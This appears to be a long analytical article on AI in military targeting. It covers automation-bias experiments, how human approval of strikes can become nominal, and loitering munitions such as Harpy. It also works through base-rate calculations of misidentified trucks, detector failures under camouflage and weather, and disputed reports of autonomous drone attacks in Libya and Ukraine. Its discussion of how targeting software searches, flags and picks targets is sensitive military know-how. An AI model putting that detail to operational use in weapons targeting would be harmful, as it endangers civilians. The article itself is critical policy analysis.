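### A thousand targets a day in Iran

The American use of AI in this year's war against Iran raises a similar worry. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP, in a report carried by Gulf News, that "the Americans engaged as many as 1,000 targets per day". He gave this as an example of the growing use of AI in target generation, but the figure is for targets engaged, which may not all have been generated by AI.

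The quotation doesn't support that claim, because it counts targets that American forces attacked, and Rickli did not say how many of them the software had found. Some may have come from lists that staff had prepared before the war. "As many as" also suggests a peak rather than a daily average. The figure is one analyst's estimate rather than an official count.

There is better evidence that AI sped up the work. Drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, Kahn and colleagues write that US Central Command made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with data from many sources. They say it got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, and helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Their account agrees with Rickli's about the scale, but the software they describe informs people who still make the decision.

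A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, but each review can take longer than that because many people can work in parallel. Before the war, according to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps with Maven and twenty people had matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with over 2,000. If twenty people each worked twelve hours on 1,000 targets, each target would get about 14 minutes of one person's time, compared with 24 hours if 2,000 people did the work. The number of people who reviewed targets in the Iran war is not public, so the rate of attack alone can't show whether they were rubber-stamping. But these figures do show how much less review each target can get if software replaces staff and commanders use the labor saved to attack more targets.

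### Experiments on automation bias

Unlike wartime accounts, experiments can measure how often people accept advice that the researchers know to be wrong. The tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking is called automation bias. In the largest military-themed experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia.

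Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten more with parts of the aircraft hidden and 10 or 7 seconds for each. After answering, they usually received advice, which the researchers said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

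Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20% of the time. The figure was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people too confident in AI.

These percentages are not rates of automation bias, because they include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, or 53%, when guessing would get 50%, so it was reasonable for them to take advice.

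Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer.

| | West Point cadets | Matched civilians |
|---|---|---|
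| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of rounds with wrong advice, after statistical adjustment | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The third row shows that when the AI was wrong, about one cadet answer in twelve followed it, compared with nearly one in five civilian answers. The uncertainty ranges, 4–12% and 15–21%, do not overlap. The paper suggests that military education may explain the gap, but the comparison can't establish that, because the civilians came from nine countries and answered three years earlier. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, although the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

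The total in the last row seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in four-ninths of them, there were about 524 easy rounds with advice, close to the 516 the paper counts. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. This could explain the result, which Kahn and colleagues read as a sign that both groups distrusted good advice. The 8.3% figure probably also understates how often cadets gave up a right answer, since in some rounds they had already made the same mistake as the AI.

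The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians hardly reacted. The researchers had randomised the accuracy of the advice, so the "tested" adviser was no more likely to be right, but the paper treats the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. Cadets who respond to such labels will be well protected only if the testing was sound.

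Other experiments differ on how much people defer to machines. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to tell enemy combatants from civilians in two simulations. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot disagreed with them, even though it did so at random. It made no difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. By contrast, *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advice on ethical decisions in the military, reports that no participant who got advice from a robot mentioned following it blindly. But people who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so, which weakens this evidence.

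Pathologists tested in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) were also reluctant to accept AI suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right. Wrong suggestions still caused some errors they probably wouldn't have made alone, and time pressure appeared to make these errors worse. If time pressure affects soldiers the same way, the cadets' 8.3% may be too optimistic for a crew under attack.

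Two further features of the aircraft experiments suggest that people would defer more in real targeting. First, participants committed to their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas an officer reviewing a proposed target often sees the machine's answer first. Second, the advice was wrong half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Patriot crews similarly became complacent after long periods in which nothing went wrong. More accurate software may therefore leave people worse at catching the mistakes it still makes.

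The aircraft experiments also tested only approval, since participants just had to accept or reject advice. They did not test vetoes, which require a person to notice that a machine is about to do something wrong and stop it, the task Hawley thinks people do worst.

### What makes approval real

An approval is real if the person could refuse and would refuse a wrong target. That requires enough time for a check that could change the decision, and how much time depends on the check. An operator can see in a few seconds that an ambulance has parked beside a truck, but needs far longer to find out who owns the truck. The Patriot crew had about a minute, three times as long as the Lavender officer described, and still shot down a friendly Tornado.

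They mostly lacked evidence that did not come from the software whose proposal they were checking. With a working data link to headquarters, they might have learned that a British aircraft was on its way home. In an article on The Cove, an Australian author proposes five questions that a legal adviser should put to the commander before an AI-proposed strike. The first is whether the target is lawful on evidence held "independent of the AI". The author also suggests a second approver for riskier strikes. A second person helps less if both are looking at the same screen. It would probably help more if reviewers recorded their own judgement before seeing the machine's, as the participants in the aircraft experiments did.

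Reviewers also need the authority to refuse, in practice as well as on paper. The Cove article describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike proposed by an ally's software, based on intelligence from people the commander has never met, and reminds such officers that they "can say no". Refusing is harder when superiors are demanding more targets, as the columnist writing about Lavender says they were. Reviewers must also know what their orders will do. The officer in the F-18 case had the authority to withhold approval but did not know that he was giving it.

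Reviewers who check carefully will refuse some proposals, unless the software is almost never wrong. If one proposal in ten is wrong, the chance that 100 in a row are all correct is about 1 in 38,000, so reviewers who approve all 100 have almost certainly missed an error. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the chance is 37%, and 100 straight approvals would be only weak evidence of a missed error. A low refusal rate can therefore be a warning sign only when someone has measured the software's error rate separately. An armed force could also test its reviewers directly by adding proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many they approve.

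## The machine searches an area for a kind of target

When an army sends a drone to find any truck in a square kilometre, nobody sees the truck before the software picks it, whereas a person who approves a strike has seen the proposed target, if only for a few seconds.

After launch, the drone flies to the search area and switches on its sensors. The software scores how well each object it detects fits the target profile. If the score exceeds a threshold people set before launch, the software flags the object as a match. When it finds several matches, it picks one using a rule its designers also chose beforehand, such as taking the nearest. The drone then dives at that object under terminal guidance, as Lipa's Bumblebee dived at the building he had marked.

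The profile can only contain what a sensor can measure. According to *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the promised gains in precision depend on sorting potential targets into categories. A commander who wants to stop ammunition from reaching the front therefore has to settle for a category such as "truck", because the software can't detect what a truck is carrying.

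Michael Horowitz, who co-authored the aircraft experiments, described a modern version in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A loitering munition flies to an area, turns on its seeker and looks for Russian tanks, using an algorithm trained on very good data about them. He was describing what engineers can now build, not a particular weapon in service.

### Harpy

The best-known weapon of this kind is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that dates from the early 1990s. It circles over an area until it detects the emissions of an air-defence radar, then dives onto the radar and explodes. The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), calls it "fully autonomous and independent" in its brochure *HARPY* (2025). Just Security says only that Harpy was "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's definition.

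IAI says crews can launch Harpy without knowing where the target is. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares it with HARM, a missile that also homes in on radars. HARM detonates about 4.5 minutes after launch and has a range of about 55 miles. Harpy can search for 2.5 hours and travel more than 300 miles. During that search, a mobile radar can drive away and another that the crew never knew about can switch on, whereas little is likely to change in HARM's 4.5 minutes.

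CEPA, a Washington think tank, says Harpy can stay in the air for up to nine hours. The two figures may be for different versions, since IAI now advertises "extended loitering capability".

CEPA considers Harpy predictable because it attacks only within a holding area and radio frequency range that a person selected beforehand, and because it can't learn new rules. But what it hits also depends on which radars are transmitting there, which the crew may not know. Brookings likens such weapons to airborne mines, and the comparison fits here because someone who lays a mine knows what will set it off without knowing who will step on it.

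### Radars, trucks and people

CNAS (2014), another Washington think tank, noted that Harpy's technology is not particularly sophisticated and that it has been possible to build such a weapon for decades. Simple technology is enough because a working radar is unusually easy to recognise. It has to transmit to detect aircraft, and a receiver can compare the frequency and pattern of its signal with those of known radars, even at night or in fog. Airports, ships and weather services also use radar, so the choice of frequency range and area still matters. Harpy loses the signal if the crew switch the radar off.

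A target can match what the machine is searching for and still be a bad one to strike. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, warned in an interview reported by Știrile ProTV's *„Roboții ucigași” și dilema etică a războiului modern* that radar-seeking munitions might hit infrastructure that civilians also use. A radar's signal carries no information about the people or buildings next to it.

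A truck does not normally transmit anything that identifies it as military. Its appearance on camera changes with the weather, the viewing angle, the load and the mud on its sides. Armies and haulage companies may also use the same model. Often a truck is a military target only because of its cargo, which may be hidden under a tarpaulin. People are even harder to identify as lawful targets, because a soldier can come under the protection of the law of war within a minute while still wearing the same uniform.

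IAI has nevertheless moved beyond weapons that target only radars. Its newer Mini Harpy combines a radar seeker with cameras. *MINI HARPY* (2025), which is IAI's sales material rather than a test report, advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types", including targets that emit nothing.

### The same software in different areas

Suppose a search area contains 4 military trucks and 40 civilian ones, and the software recognises 90% of the military trucks but mistakes 5% of the civilian trucks for military ones. On average, it will flag 3.6 military trucks and 2 civilian trucks, so about 36% of its flags will be wrong. A drone that attacks the first truck it flags therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of hitting a civilian truck, even though the software classifies 95% of civilian trucks correctly.

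If the army sends the same drone to an area with 200 civilian trucks, the software will still flag 3.6 military trucks on average, but it will also flag 10 civilian ones, so about 74% of its flags will be wrong.

If an area has M military and C civilian trucks, and the software flags a share r of the military trucks and a share f of the civilian ones, the expected share of flags that are wrong is fC / (rM + fC). The software's designers influence r and f, while the person who chooses the search area largely determines M and C.

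| Search area | Military trucks | Civilian trucks | Correct flags expected | Wrong flags expected | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road closed to civilians | 4 | 0 | 3.6 | 0 | 0% |
| Countryside | 4 | 40 | 3.6 | 2 | 36% |
| Edge of a town | 4 | 200 | 3.6 | 10 | 74% |
| Countryside after the military trucks have left | 0 | 40 | 0 | 2 | 100% |

The last row shows the case where the intelligence is out of date and no targets remain in the area. The software still has an 87% chance of flagging at least one civilian truck.

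Getting better at recognising military trucks hardly helps at the edge of the town. Even if the software found all four military trucks, 71% of the trucks it flagged would be civilian. To cut that to 10% without missing more military trucks, it would have to reduce the share of civilian trucks it mistakes for military ones from 5% to 0.2%.

With a stricter threshold, the software might flag 60% of military trucks and 1% of civilian ones. At the edge of the town, it would then average 2.4 correct flags and 2 wrong ones. The commander would get a third fewer correct flags on average, and 45% of all flags would still be wrong. Searching the countryside with the original threshold would reduce the share of wrong flags further, to 36%.

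The length of the search matters for the same reason. A drone that watches a road for an hour will see more civilian trucks than one that watches it for five minutes. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the ICRC calls for limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use, and for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

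Armed forces had mostly kept to such limits, and to places without civilians, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2021). Those conditions are close to the first row of the table, so a good record under them would be little evidence of how the weapons would perform on a busy road.

The calculation also assumes that the software is equally likely to misidentify any civilian truck. In *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, a 2021 speech as president of the ICRC, Maurer described a weapon that starts striking all civilian buses over a wide area because they happen to be shaped like troop transports, while its user has no way to switch it off. In the truck example, the 5% might consist entirely of one civilian model that the software always gets wrong. If half of the 40 civilian trucks in the countryside were that model, the software would flag all 20, and about 85%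 of its flags would be wrong.

### Camouflage, weather and unfamiliar scenes

Error rates measured in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) tested this with camouflage in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*. Working mainly at TNO, a Dutch research institute, they trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. They scored it from 0 to 100 by mean average precision, which combines how well it locates a vehicle with how well it identifies the type. The score fell from 86.6 for uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 for camouflaged ones, and was lowest, at 54.1, for vehicles covered in foliage.

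The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures. This raised the score on real camouflaged vehicles to 69.9, recovering slightly less than half of the loss. The altered pictures did not help with multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide vehicles from several kinds of sensor. The score there fell from 75.4 to 70.9, although results varied enough between training runs that the drop may be due to chance.

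These scores don't measure the share of vehicles recognised, so they can't replace the 90% in the truck example. The photographs were also mostly close-ups taken from the ground. The vehicles in them were generally clearly visible, and the difficulty was telling similar types apart. A drone high above a wood may not detect a vehicle under netting at all. But a drone searching for any tank doesn't need to identify the model.

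*Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) reports another TNO experiment, in which researchers covered parts of vehicle photographs with grey marks. One model, choosing among 18 types of vehicle, was correct for 81% of the clear photographs. When streaks imitating rain covered about 80% of the picture and broke up the whole vehicle, its accuracy fell by 60.2 percentage points, to about 21%. Solid bars covering the same share left whole pieces of the vehicle visible and lowered accuracy by only 21.6 points.

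Van Woerden and colleagues mention smoke as a battlefield condition but did not test it. Thin smoke across the whole picture might act more like the rain, and a thick cloud over half of the vehicle more like the bars, but that is speculation.

The researchers also adapted a second model to their vehicle types by training only its final layer, which raised its accuracy on clear photographs from 55.6% to 88.0%. Averaged across all levels of simulated snow, the model kept 54% of its clear-photo accuracy before this training and 36% after it, so its average accuracy in snow rose only from about 30% to about 32%. An army that tested the model only on clear photographs would see a gain of 32 points but get almost none of it in snow.

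Software that recognises fewer military vehicles can endanger civilians even if it mistakes no more civilian vehicles for military ones, because the drone's target is then more likely to be civilian. Suppose the enemy in the countryside example camouflages its trucks so well that the software recognises 45% of them instead of 90%. It will then flag 1.8 military trucks and 2 civilian ones on average, so more than half of its flags will be wrong.

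An army can catch such changes only if it keeps checking the software after deployment. DoD (2023) requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to be monitored for changes in the environment, data inputs and use that could cause failures. Practice may be less thorough. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials from ten military AI projects, some of which identify targets. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the survey doesn't show that weapons already in service go unmonitored.

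### Soldiers who have stopped fighting

The law of war protects soldiers who are surrendering or who are wounded and out of the fight. Gisel points out that a soldier's status can change after a person activates a weapon but before it fires. A target profile based on a uniform, a rifle or body heat would still fit the soldier after the change.

Georgia Haines, a legal adviser with the Red Cross, worries in WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* that autonomous weapons can't understand "contextual signals" the way a person can. Her warning is based on the technology the Red Cross has seen, not on a test result. There is also little evidence from combat. In August 2026, The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reported that fully autonomous weapons were not known to have been used against people, although there are contested reports of such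 use from some battlefields.

Part of the difficulty is that, on camera, a wounded soldier lying still may look much like a sniper lying still. Raised hands are clearer, but people also surrender by dropping their weapons, waving a cloth or lying down. If the software spared everyone with raised hands, some fighters would raise their hands to get past it, although the law of war forbids feigning surrender in order to attack.

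Human soldiers also misread these situations, and they may shoot because they are afraid. A drone has no crew to protect, so its designers could make it hold fire in doubtful cases. This would help only if the software could identify those cases.

### When a tank formation scatters

Just Security's example of a tank formation shows the limits of a "specific target group", because the tanks have twenty minutes to scatter before the swarm of drones arrives.

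A tank driving cross-country at 15 km/h covers 5 km in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 79 square kilometres. Suppose the formation had ten tanks and the circle also contains six others. The software may recognise all sixteen as tanks, but nothing about a tank's shape shows whether it was in the formation. If the drones attack any tank they find, they are searching for a class of target, and the commander's choice of those ten tanks no longer determines which tanks they attack.

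According to Just Security, such a hunt would "arguably break the chain of human judgment", even if the drones stayed within the area the brigade sent them to search. If the hunt then violated the law of war, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

The Pentagon's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles suggests one standard, that the seeker should be likely to detect only the selected targets. A swarm that reached the formation after two minutes, in a valley with no other tanks, could meet that standard, since each tank would have moved at most 500 metres. So could a swarm that received each tank's position from a surveillance drone that had tracked the formation throughout. It would be much harder to argue that a swarm met the standard if it arrived after twenty minutes and six other tanks were nearby. The glossary gives no minimum probability,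 so some cases in between will remain open to argument.

The distinction may not matter much in practice for tanks, because an enemy tank from another formation is usually a lawful target too. It matters more for trucks. If a commander approves an attack on a convoy of four military trucks, and the convoy scatters into an area with 200 civilian trucks, the drones will probably hit a civilian truck instead.

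DoD requires autonomous weapons that need senior approval to be designed to complete their engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do that, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A swarm that arrives to find the formation gone could send pictures to an operator, who would choose which tanks to attack, but this needs a working link. If jamming has cut the link, the rule requires the swarm to give up the attack.

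## Reported attacks in which the machine chose the target

In each case below, someone has claimed that a weapon attacked, or set out to attack, an object that no person had picked. Armed forces rarely publish what a drone's software did on a particular flight, and nobody has released a flight record that would settle any of these claims. The public evidence is mostly wreckage and statements by officials and manufacturers.

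A camera and a computer in a drone's wreckage do not prove that the drone chose its target. The same parts can keep a drone on its route, keep it on a truck that an operator has marked, or search for a truck that nobody has seen. The machine chooses the target only in the last case.

### A Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2020, forces of Libya's UN-backed government routed troops loyal to General Khalifa Haftar near Tripoli. In a report to the Security Council a year later, *Letter dated 8 March 2021 from the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), the UN Panel of Experts on Libya suggested that autonomous weapons had been used in the pursuit.

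The claim is based on a short passage, which the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces. The panel wrote that supply convoys and retreating soldiers were "hunted down and remotely engaged". It attributed these attacks to unmanned combat aircraft "or" to lethal autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, and to other loitering munitions. The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition made by the Turkish company STM.

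Because of the "or", the sentence would still be true if ordinary piloted drones had carried out every attack. "Remotely" is also an odd word for a weapon without an operator, although the panel may have meant only that the attacks came from a distance. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) left "remotely" out of its quotation. It opened by stating that a drone able to select its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed".

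The panel also wrote that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets" without a data connection to an operator. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* calls this a report of "possible use". An attack without a connection doesn't show that the weapon chose its target, since Lipa's Bumblebee attacked without one after he had marked a building. The panel called the capability "fire, forget and find", which suggests that the weapons could search for targets, but a crew can also use such a weapon without its search mode.

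There is little physical evidence. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, remnants found in Libya came from a Kargu-2, but it is not clear who deployed the drone. The remnants show that the weapon was in the country, which was important to a panel monitoring an arms embargo, but they don't show which mode the crew had chosen. Axios notes that it is also unclear whether the attack killed anyone, although the panel implied that it probably did.

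STM has denied that the Kargu-2 attacks without an operator's command. The company knows its product better than the panel did, but it also had a reason to deny a story about killer robots. IAI, by contrast, advertises Harpy as fully autonomous, so a manufacturer's account needs checking whether it claims autonomy or denies it.

Nobody has reported what target class, search area or time limit the operators set before launch, so even if the panel was right, it is impossible to say how much of the choice of target the software would have made.

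### Ten quadcopters near Bakhmut

Oleksandr Kokhanovskyi, who heads Aero Center and is also developing automatic interceptors, made a more specific claim to New Scientist in June 2026. He described a trial about two years earlier near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. According to Channel 24's report of his account, Ukrainian forces launched ten quadcopters in a "Terminator" mode during a counteroffensive. The drones flew to a set area and used AI to search it. After launch, nobody could see their video, steer them or call them off.

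People therefore chose the area, and the software reportedly chose everything that was hit in it. It is less clear what target class people had set. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* quotes Kokhanovskyi as saying, "Everything it sees will be killed." He can't have meant this literally, because the software needs some profile to tell a target from a tree. But if the profile was any person or vehicle, the drones would have attacked a surrendering soldier or a civilian who had stayed behind.

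After the trial, operators flew ordinary drones over the area to look at the results. Kokhanovskyi said they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This inspection is the only evidence that the quadcopters hit anything, and no one has published footage of the attack. On an active front, artillery or a piloted drone could have killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck. Pictures of the spot from just before the launch, or fragments of the quadcopters beside the truck, would help rule that out, but neither has been made public.

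The result also fits poorly with the description of the weapon. Even if a separate drone hit each soldier and the truck, only three of the ten succeeded. The other seven may have found nothing, missed, broken down or attacked something that the inspection did not find. The operators had no link to the drones, so they could not tell which of these had happened.

Kokhanovskyi's account calls for caution because he is its only source, he sells drones, and, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers*, he told the story at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. It is still plausible, because someone inventing a success would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and many of the governments he might sell to are wary of weapons that kill without supervision.

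No one has directly contradicted Kokhanovskyi's account of the 2024 trial. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, of Ukraine's 21st separate unmanned systems regiment, told reporters that his soldiers use drones that lock onto targets and guide themselves over the last metres, but none that select and attack targets without an operator. He was describing his own regiment's current practice, so his statement does not rule out a single trial elsewhere in 2024. Channel 24 reports that the trial remained a single experiment because Ukrainian rules in effect require a person to make the final decision. AVBrief says only that Kokhanovskyi's company has not repeated it, which leaves open what other companies have done.

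Reports have stated the claim more firmly as it has spread. Tom's Hardware's headline called the trial the "first autonomous killings of humans", which would be true only if no such killings had happened in Libya. Two months later, its article *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* mentioned the 2024 killings in passing, as a fact. The same sentence cites Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, but doesn't make clear whether he had confirmed the killings or the site was repeating its earlier story. If he did confirm them, the account has a second source.

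### The V2U

Ukrainian investigators have taken apart Russia's V2U loitering munition, but there is no well-documented attack in which it chose the target.

The V2U has been in combat use since February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That June, Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that one contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and other machines that process camera images. The agency said the computer enables the drone to select targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. It also said the drone navigates by comparing live camera images with photographs of the terrain loaded before launch, which it thought was probably a response to Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation.

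Navigation alone would explain both the camera and the computer. Navigation software matches camera images with a picture of a known place, while targeting software has to recognise a kind of object that may not appear in any earlier picture of that spot. A Jetson can run either program, so an investigator needs to know which software was installed. The public summaries of the V2U findings describe the parts in much more detail than the program.

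The parts also included an Intel wireless adapter, so the list doesn't show that the V2U flew without contact. The adapter may have been for loading maps on the ground or for communicating with other drones.

Ukraine has reported the same computer in an upgraded Shahed and in a cruise missile, the S-71M. A Ukrainian general said it handled object recognition in the Shahed. The computer's presence does not by itself show that a weapon chooses its own target. Armed forces usually fire cruise missiles at fixed sites that they have chosen in advance, and a missile can use this kind of computer to recognise the right building.

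Tom's Hardware refers to months of "self-targeting trials" with the V2U before Russia began similar flights with another drone in May 2026. But The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, writes that no one had reported any deaths from Russian tests of independent targeting before July 2026. By then the V2U had been in use for 17 months. It may have picked targets many times in that period, but it may also have flown mostly to places that operators had chosen.

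### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case involves the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone that Russia makes in large numbers. On 6 July 2026, one exploded beside a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city about a dozen kilometres from the front. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The New York Times investigated the attack and published its findings on 24 August. Ukrainian officers and drone experts told the paper that Russian operators had sent the drone to that particular gas station. Near the station, the drone's software was meant to pick the exact object to hit, probably a propane tank.

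The drone did not reach a tank. *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary*, an account of the investigation in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, describes it descending steeply towards the station and hitting the wall of a building next to it. According to Tom's Hardware, the building was an apartment block, and people were sheltering below. Bubynets had tried to run as the drone flew towards her, and died after reaching hospital.

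The three people therefore died after the drone failed to fly around a building. The software had not selected them, and there is no evidence that it had been trained to look for people. It may have recognised a tank and begun the steep descent to attack it, but the descent may also have been programmed to bring the station into the camera's view. Tom's Hardware writes that the drone had already chosen its final target, while Meduza more cautiously describes only how experts believe such drones work.

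The lack of a pilot may still have contributed to the failure. Someone watching the video might have seen the wall, or the people below it, in time. But piloted drones also hit walls, and a pilot might have kept going. An exploding full propane tank might have killed more people than the explosion at the wall did, so the attack would have endangered civilians even if it had gone as planned.

Without a link, nobody could have intervened during the flight. If the drone flew 15 km at 25 metres a second, the speed in the earlier examples, the flight took ten minutes. By comparison, a NORDA pilot who hands over at the maximum distance gives up control for about 80 seconds. A gas station can fill with cars or empty in ten minutes, and the people who launched the Molniya could not have known how many cars would be there at impact.

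### What investigators found

Ukrainian investigators examined wreckage from several Molniyas that had struck Zaporizhzhia. Meduza lists the evidence, which varies a good deal in strength.

The drones had no antennas for contact with an operator, and the group of about six that included the fatal one sent no radio signals. This is good evidence that nobody was flying them. An operator can steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable without using radio, but that is unlikely here because investigators would probably have noticed the spool of cable. Rzeczpospolita points out that a missing antenna doesn't prove that the drone selected its own target, because it could have been following a programmed route.

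The cameras are slight further evidence that the machine chose the target. With no link, only the onboard computer could have used their pictures. But as with the V2U, the computer might have needed them only to navigate.

Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. Reporters photographed two of them, and Nvidia confirmed that they were its products. The company says it doesn't sell them in Russia and can't track used ones. Kateryna Bondar, who studies military AI at CSIS, called the computer the best evidence that Russia is experimenting with autonomous AI. Nvidia's confirmation is the only part of the forensic case from outside Ukraine, apart from what the reporters saw themselves. It identifies only the hardware, because Nvidia could not have told from a photograph what software the computers were running.

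The strongest evidence is the drone's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. According to the Ukrainian experts, it held terrain images for navigation and, separately, code that showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to recognise and attack. Rzeczpospolita reports that these included propane tanks. A drone that only followed a route or flew to fixed coordinates would not need a list of target types. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, described the system as a pre-programmed tool that its makers had trained in virtual reality to track specific objects.

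If the experts read the code correctly, it rules out the simplest innocent explanation for the computer. But no one outside the Ukrainian side appears to have checked their reading, and the code is not public. With access to it, other engineers could test whether it recognises propane tanks and, more importantly, whether a match causes the drone to attack. The software might recognise a tank only to correct the last few metres of a flight to coordinates an operator had entered.

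It is also uncertain which drone the code came from. Meduza reports that, according to Ukrainian officials, the unencrypted computer was in the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware writes that investigators recovered readable computers both from this attack and from intact test drones. But according to Rzeczpospolita, the two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The Insider says the computers were in the wreckage of "other Russian drones". The investigators may have recovered the fatal drone's computer but not shown it. If they did not recover it, the case that this drone chose its own target depends on its resemblance to others.

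Ukraine had found drones with a camera, a computer and no antenna before 6 July, and its officials say Russia had been testing AI-guided drones around the city since May. If the fatal drone flew in a silent group with others of the same kind, it probably had similar equipment. But an army testing new software may well load different versions into different drones, or send some on fixed routes for comparison.

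The investigators and the officers who supplied the rest of the account are from a country that Russia is attacking, so they have an interest in showing that Russia uses a widely feared weapon against civilians and in stopping American chips from reaching Russian factories. They also have the best access to the wreckage, and they let foreign reporters photograph it, which meant that others could contradict them on at least some points.

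Workers in the city have hung about 240 miles of netting over roads, which would also stop piloted drones. They have also propped plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks. The sheets would do little against a drone flying to coordinates, and a human pilot would probably recognise the tanks anyway, but they might fool software that identifies tanks by their shape, as camouflage fooled the Dutch vehicle detector. This suggests only that the defenders believe what they say about the drones. If the city recorded how often drones hit covered and uncovered tanks, the results could be evidence of how the drones choose targets.

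Many news sites have carried the story, but their articles mostly summarize the same Times investigation and don't confirm it independently. Tom's Hardware and The Insider report that Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killing civilians, while Rzeczpospolita reports her saying it would be the first if the findings were confirmed. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, goes further and describes the deaths as the first Russia has inflicted "without a human in the loop", which would include soldiers. That broader claim is much harder to support, because an army has little chance of learning how an enemy drone chose a soldier at the front.

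### Was the target a propane tank or the gas station?

Even if the Ukrainian account is correct in every detail, it is debatable whether the software chose the target or only which part of it to hit.

Armed forces often treat a whole site as one target with several aim points. On that view, the operators selected the target when they entered the gas station into the software, which then only had to choose an aim point, as some of the Spiderweb drones may have done. The Molniya might then count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, even without an antenna. Tom's Hardware uses both descriptions in one article, "final target" and "final aim point."

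Meduza and Rzeczpospolita treat the tank as the target and say that the system removes people from the final choice. That description is better if the software could have attacked any of several things. Local officials told the Times that the drones had attacked gas stations, fuel pumps and propane tanks, as well as military sites. A station may have a dozen pumps and a tank or two, each with different people near it. If nobody decided which of them to hit, the machine selected the target in the narrow sense.

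How far the drone was allowed to search matters more than what it is called. If it would attack only objects within 30 metres of the coordinates, the operators had largely determined the target. If it would fly on until it found a tank, it might attack one in a factory or a back garden several streets away, and the operators would have chosen little more than where the search began. The code may limit the search distance, but no such limit appears in the published findings.

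Even on the second reading, people had a larger part in choosing the target here than in the example of a drone hunting trucks, because propane tanks stay in one place. Whoever sent the drone to a gas station in a city could expect it to find fuel there and people to be nearby. Nobody claims that the software chose the civilian site, so it would be a mistake to blame the software for that choice.

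### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

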